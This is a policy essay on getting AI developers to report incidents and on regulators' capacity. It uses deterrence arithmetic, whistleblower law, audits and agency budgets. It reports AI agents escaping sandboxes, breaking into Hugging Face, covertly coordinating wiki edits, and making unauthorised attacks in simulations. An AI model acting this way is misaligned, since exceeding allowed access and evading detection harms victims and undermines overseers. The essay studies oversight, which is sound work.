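*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) studies how governments can get people to report their own harmful acts. Suppose a company that hides a violation has a 30 percent chance of having to pay a $100 million fine, so hiding costs it $30 million on average. If the fine for confessing is slightly less than $30 million, the company will do better by confessing, and it will still have about as much reason to avoid the violation. When it confesses, the government saves the expense of catching it, and the company faces a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

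AI developers face a harder choice because a fine is only a small part of what a report costs them. The same reasoning can include the other costs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| R | Cost of reporting, such as investigations, lawsuits and bad publicity | $50 million |
| q | Chance that the authorities find out anyway | 30% |
| F | Fine for failing to report | $1 million |
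| L | Extra loss from being caught hiding the incident | To be found |

A developer that cares only about money reports when

R < q·(F + R + L)

R appears on both sides because a developer that gets caught still faces the investigations and publicity it was trying to avoid.

Without L, hiding the incident costs an average of $15.3 million and reporting it costs $50 million, so the company keeps quiet. It reports only if L exceeds about $116 million. The answer depends heavily on the chance of discovery:

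| Chance of discovery | L needed before the company reports |
|---|---|
| 10% | $449 million |
| 30% | $116 million |
| 60% | $32 million |
| 90% | $5 million |

A fine would have to be about $117 million to have the same effect as L, but California's maximum is $1 million. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover would be enough for any company with turnover above $3.9 billion, if the company expected to pay the maximum.

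Lowering the cost of reporting also helps. At a 30 percent chance of discovery, each $10 million cut in that cost reduces the L needed by about $23 million. The government can promise not to fine companies that report promptly, but it can't stop customers from leaving or victims from suing.

OpenAI's experience shows how much legal trouble disclosure can bring. After it admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California opened an investigation and then served a subpoena. In November the state sued, alleging that OpenAI's lack of safeguards had led to the attack (CalMatters, *California is suing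 OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

These actions may be justified, and OpenAI might have faced them even if it had stayed silent. Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days before OpenAI came forward, so OpenAI had reason to think the chance of discovery was well above 30 percent. But a developer whose agents escaped unnoticed would see what happened to OpenAI and conclude that silence was safer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that while reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

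### What a developer loses if it gets caught

Lawsuits are one source of L. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state wants damages, some of the company's profits and up to $10,000 per violation. A court would have to find about 11,600 violations for the penalties alone to reach $116 million. It could conceivably find that many if each misled customer counts as a violation, but not if the company hid a single escape that no customer knew about.

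Contracts could also discourage developers from hiding escapes. A bank or a government department could require its AI supplier to disclose escapes, and cancel the contract if the supplier hid one. This would put more pressure on a developer that depends on a few large customers than on one with millions of small subscribers.

Losing a licence could cost a developer more than either. If a developer earned $5 million a week from a model, a suspension of just over 23 weeks would cost it $116 million. Cruise lost its driverless permits after California said it had left out part of a crash when describing it. A permit system can therefore make a reporting duty work better, because the agency can take away a permit that is valuable to the developer.

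The agency could easily undo this by suspending companies that report honestly. If a report led to a ten-week suspension, the cost of reporting would double to $100 million, and L would have to exceed $232 million. The agency should still suspend a model that is too dangerous to leave running, but otherwise it should save suspensions for companies that hide things.

### How hidden incidents come to light

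In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents apparently made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki, where they seem to have coordinated with one another. Although the edits were on a public website, researchers discovered this only in late August, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter also spoke to journalists (Reuters, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, 2026).

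Nobody can calculate the chance of discovery from such cases, because hidden incidents aren't counted. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* made this point in July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed escapes. Other developers may have had escapes they hadn't disclosed, and Meta disclosed incidents of its own soon afterwards.

Employees are the most likely to know about an escape from an internal test. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, examined 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They recommend financial rewards, protection from retaliation, anonymous reporting, enough staff to handle the reports, and advice for people still deciding whether to report. These recommendations are sensible, but all 30 people had come forward, so the cases are weaker evidence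 of what keeps others quiet.

Whistleblower rewards would be hard to fund from California's fines. Even if the state gave an employee 30 percent of a $1 million penalty, that $300,000 might be less than the value of the company shares the employee risked losing. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. SB 53 doesn't address this, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

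Engineers can't easily report an incident anonymously when only a few of them know about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could meet every employee for the same length of time, so that the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. This would be practical at a company with a few thousand staff but not at one with 100,000.

California's protection for AI whistleblowers is narrower than that in some other industries. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, even if nobody has been hurt. Early drafts of SB 53 also covered contractors and board members, but amendments in September 2025 removed them. A representative of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said the aim was to protect the public without exposing companies' trade secrets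 or letting people use the law against them unfairly.

The newspaper's criticism is partly overstated. LawAI explains that California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a legal violation, including a developer's failure to report a critical safety incident. For dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. Contractors get no protection, although developers often hire them to test models for safety. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue.

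California's narrow definition of an incident makes this worse. If the law didn't require OpenAI to report the July break-in, an engineer who told the state about it would have needed another ground for protection, such as a reasonable belief that the break-in was illegal. New York's general whistleblower law would have helped the engineer more, since it also covers serious dangers to public health and safety that break no law.

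Audits could uncover incidents that no employee reports, but developers currently decide how much most auditors see. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its escaped agents. It limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the problem. Most of the period when agents were editing the German wiki fell outside those 18 days.

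An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. California has since passed laws on voluntary audits and a register of auditors, but neither law requires developers to hire an auditor (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Illinois does require audits, which will reveal more if the auditor, not the company, chooses which weeks and logs to examine.

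Cloud providers, which rent computing power to other companies, have records that could help reveal an undeclared training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests also requiring them to track unusually heavy use of a model after training. To do this, a provider would have to learn something about what its customer was doing, which is more intrusive than counting chips. Tracking heavy use might also miss a dangerous use that needed little computation. A company that owns its data centres would be reporting on itself. Cloud records are therefore better for checking whether a developer has crossed a compute threshold than for finding incidents.

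Victims can also report critical safety incidents in California, where the Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from the public. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems on its own, and it could tell from more than 17,000 automated actions that the attacker was probably an AI agent. But the state's form includes a question about why the incident qualifies under the law, and Hugging Face couldn't have known then whether the agent ran on a frontier model or whose it was. The state could accept incomplete reports from victims and ask each frontier developer to search its logs for a match. A developer that had hidden an escape would then have to admit it or lie to the government.

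## What each system demands of an agency

An agency can collect incident reports with an online form and a few clerks, but it needs people who understand frontier models to act on them. Prior approval requires the same expertise but more people, and every developer waits if there are too few. Outsiders are less likely to notice a shortage in a reporting system, because reports can pile up unread.

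### The agencies that exist

CAISI, the American testing centre, can't demand to see a model. It relies on voluntary agreements with five developers, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no one has to act on what CAISI finds. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the government forced the model's withdrawal in June, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision.

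CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP, an American think tank, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes part of a loan. IFP budgets roughly $350,000 a year for each employee, plus smaller amounts for overheads, contractors and computing. At those rates, $15 million pays for about 33 people.

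IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan, and $26 million to do the bare minimum. IFP wants a bigger CAISI, but its higher figure is close to what Britain already spends. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year, but Transformer reports that a House spending ceiling has limited a separate bill to $20 million.

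CAISI also has trouble keeping leaders. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now filling in. CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, and ABC News reports that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope the connection will bring more money. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

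The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain models for testing and require companies to reduce risks, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

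The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, but only a little over 40 work in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the number of people who will use the new powers at 36. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the office is adding 38 people to monitor companies, though these may be largely the same team. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

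| | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) | AISI (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 33, at IFP's rates | Over 140, about 40 of them on AI safety | More than three times CAISI's staff |
| Money | $10 million a year, or $15 million with the loan | €46.5 million, in figures from 2025 | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year |
| Access to models | By agreement | By law | By agreement |
| Power to stop a model | No | Yes | No |

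AISI can't order companies to do anything either, but Transformer credits it with more influence in its own government than CAISI has in the US government. Transformer also notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, since the companies choose what to include and some American findings may be classified.

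The state offices have a narrower job. California assigned incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York chose its Department of Financial Services, which has long experience inspecting companies because it supervises banks and insurers. Neither office can block a release, and neither started with staff who test models.

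Computing power is a smaller problem than staff for all these agencies. IFP sets aside only 8 percent of staff and overhead costs for it, because testing a model takes far less computation than training one. That could be too low for testing AI agents, whose measured abilities change when testers let them run for longer. AISI has priority access to British public supercomputers. CAISI would also need secure machines for tests that use classified information, which the Institute for Security and Technology warns would be difficult to buy and protect.

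### Why a busy agency is a slow one

Suppose an agency reviews one model at a time and can finish 12 a year, so that each review takes a month on average. If models arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, the average time from submission to decision, in years, is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If an agency can review 12 models a year and nine arrive, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(12 − 9) years, or four months. If 11 arrive, it is a full year. The agency can't use a quiet January to review a model that arrives in March, so when three models arrive together, the second and third have to wait. An agency with plenty of spare capacity soon catches up, but one near its limit may still be behind when the next group arrives.

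The break-even calculation shows how much this matters, with only the waiting time changed from the original example.

| Models submitted each year | Average time to a decision | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 months | $45 billion |
| 9 | 4 months | $89 billion |
| 10 | 6 months | $132 billion |
| 11 | 12 months | $262 billion |

The tests are the same in every row. A one-month review would break even at about $24 billion if there were no queue. The queue would keep growing with 12 or more models a year.

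Leading developers already release more models than this agency could handle. GovAI counted 375 releases by four companies over eight years, or about 47 a year, though many were minor. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex by February 2026, then GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. At that pace of roughly one important model every two months, five developers would submit 30 a year.

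A real agency would divide the work among several teams. If each team took a month per model on average, three teams could review 36 models a year. If 30 models arrived at random times during the year, a decision would take about 2.4 months on average. A fourth team would cut that to about 1.2 months, but each team would be idle more than a third of the time. A legislature looking for savings would be tempted to cut the fourth team, which would double the average time to a decision.

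Companies plan their releases, so the agency could ask them to book a date. But rivals often launch close together, which makes queues longer. An agency with a strict deadline, such as the 30 days in the American executive order, would have to do less testing when it was busy. This would keep developers from waiting longer, but they would learn less from the tests.

### Whether reporting is cheap

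Reporting seems to require much less staff time than prior approval because the agency doesn't have to examine every model. Suppose five developers send a total of 1,000 incident reports a year, and each report takes an hour to read and sort. One person could do that in little more than half a year. If 2 percent need a full investigation, about the share of mergers that receive a second request, the agency has 20 cases. Assigning four experts to each case for a month would take nearly seven full-time staff.

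If eight experts spent a month reviewing each model, prior approval of 30 models a year would need 20 full-time experts. On these assumptions, reporting would need roughly a third as many. But acting on reports takes more than ten times as much effort as reading them, so a budget that covers only the reading would leave most of the work unfunded. The saving from reporting shrinks as more reports need investigation, and if 6 percent did, the two systems would need about the same number of experts.

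An investigation is also more urgent than a review. In the earlier example, a model waiting for approval costs $50 million a week in lost benefits, whereas an escaped model might be doing $1 billion of damage a week. An agency that handles emergencies therefore needs even more spare capacity, because it can't hire experts after the report arrives. Those experts will work faster if they already know the model, which is one reason to have the same people test models and investigate incidents.

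Even reporting rules take expertise to write. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

An agency with few staff has to choose which companies to watch. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI says the AI Office has about 35 people working on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. That is sensible as long as the office also watches for smaller companies catching up.

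### Dependence on the companies

Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Collin Burns, who lost his job as CAISI's director in April, had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason he lost it. An agency that hires from industry therefore risks both favouritism and political suspicion of honest staff.

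The Institute for Security and Technology recommends keeping officials away from decisions about their former employers and making them wait before they return to industry. These rules would reduce favouritism but make government jobs less attractive, and they already pay less than industry. IFP's estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, but IFP says senior researchers would need more.

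Governments also compete with one another for staff. At least two people left the EU AI Office for Britain's AISI in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Britain had freed AISI from much of the usual bureaucracy and started it with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's funding.

Agencies use outside tools as well as outside staff. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. Scale built it through a partnership with the American centre. Meta, whose models such tests might measure, bought nearly half of Scale in 2025.

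Whoever writes a test influences which models count as dangerous. A test isn't bad just because industry wrote it, and CAISI would take much longer to build everything itself. But the Institute for Security and Technology argues that a neutral law based on industry's tests would in effect be an industry regime. It wants the government to publish its methods, get independent experts to check them and keep the final say over their content. Publishing every detail would help developers train models to pass, so the agency would have to keep some questions secret.

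Under both prior approval and after-the-fact reporting, the developer also supplies most of the evidence, including the safety case for a new model and the first account of an incident. The EU has the best means of checking this evidence. It can interview a company's staff, and it has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that a panel of 60 independent experts will support the AI Office. These experts can help interpret a suspicious record only after the office has obtained it.

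Fees could reduce the shortage of money. If five developers split the $84 million that IFP thinks CAISI needs, each would pay about $17 million a year, less than the benefit from one model over three days in the earlier example. The draft federal bill would allow some fees. But if fees funded the agency, the industry would be paying its regulator's wages and might demand firm deadlines in return, as drug companies did in 1992.

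### Ways to review less

The simplest way to save effort is to clear most models automatically and fully review only those that a quick check flags. American merger control works like this, and so would De Mooy's time limit for AI reviews. If an agency could do 12 full reviews a year and flagged three of the 30 models submitted annually, it would finish each review in about six weeks on average, provided it had other staff for the quick checks.

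The main objection to a review deadline is that an overloaded agency that misses it clears dangerous models by default. The Institute for Security and Technology raises this objection to the deadline in OpenAI's plan and suggests a limited extension instead of default clearance. The law should probably allow only one extension, to prevent repeated restarts like those in the thalidomide review.

OpenAI's plan would also save work by requiring a new review only when a later version of a model crossed a set threshold. If one release in three crossed it, 30 models would need only ten reviews. The agency with capacity for 12 reviews would still take six months on average, so it would need more staff or another way to save effort.

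A capability threshold would also miss important changes in safeguards and behaviour. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, so a test of the underlying model's ability would have given the same result for both. Such a test would not show changes in what a model tends to do either, such as GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations. The agency would therefore need short tests of safeguards and behaviour even for a model no more capable than the last one.

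For routine updates, a developer and an agency could agree on a plan in advance. One example is the FDA's plans for medical devices that use AI, which Congress authorised in 2022. The company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results would be acceptable. It can then make those changes without applying again. This would suit a hosted model that changes every week, since the agency would otherwise face about 52 applications a year for one product. But a plan can cover only foreseen changes. Further training may give a general-purpose model an ability that the plan doesn't mention, so the plan would need to require a new review if the developer finds one.

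Private auditors could take over more of the work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers, and that certified developers gain protection from some lawsuits. Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would license the auditors, according to a summary from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that large developers would need an audit every six months and that the auditors would get protection from liability. Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced the audit rules as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

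The stronger worry seems to be that the audits would be too weak. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that finds too much, and an auditor that can't be sued has less reason to be careful. Transformer notes that the draft wouldn't make developers follow an auditor's recommendations. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry object that the audits and the demands for data go too far.

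The small number of audits also weakens the case for using private firms. The federal government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many for officials to check. Auditing five AI developers twice a year would take only ten audits, and the Institute for Security and Technology argues that government staff would find it easier to stay independent. CAISI would also need experts to decide which auditors deserved a licence. Private auditors make more sense if the law covers many more companies, or if they can match industry salaries and the agency can't.

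The last option is to judge companies instead of models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses licences for deploying frontier models and possibly for developing them, which would require many separate decisions. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules should apply to the large companies at the frontier, identified by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research. Its proposal doesn't depend on licensing, but licensing each company would be a natural extension. The agency would inspect security, testing and internal use at five companies instead of reviewing 30 models, and it could cover models that the companies never release.

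The main objection is that a careful company can still build a dangerous model. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, yet it had lost control of its agents a few months earlier. An inspector who saw only the company's procedures might have approved them in both cases. A company licence would also be hard to revoke, because millions of people and businesses would lose a service at once. The agency would need smaller penalties it was willing to use, such as barring the company from running agents with internet access until it repaired its test environment.
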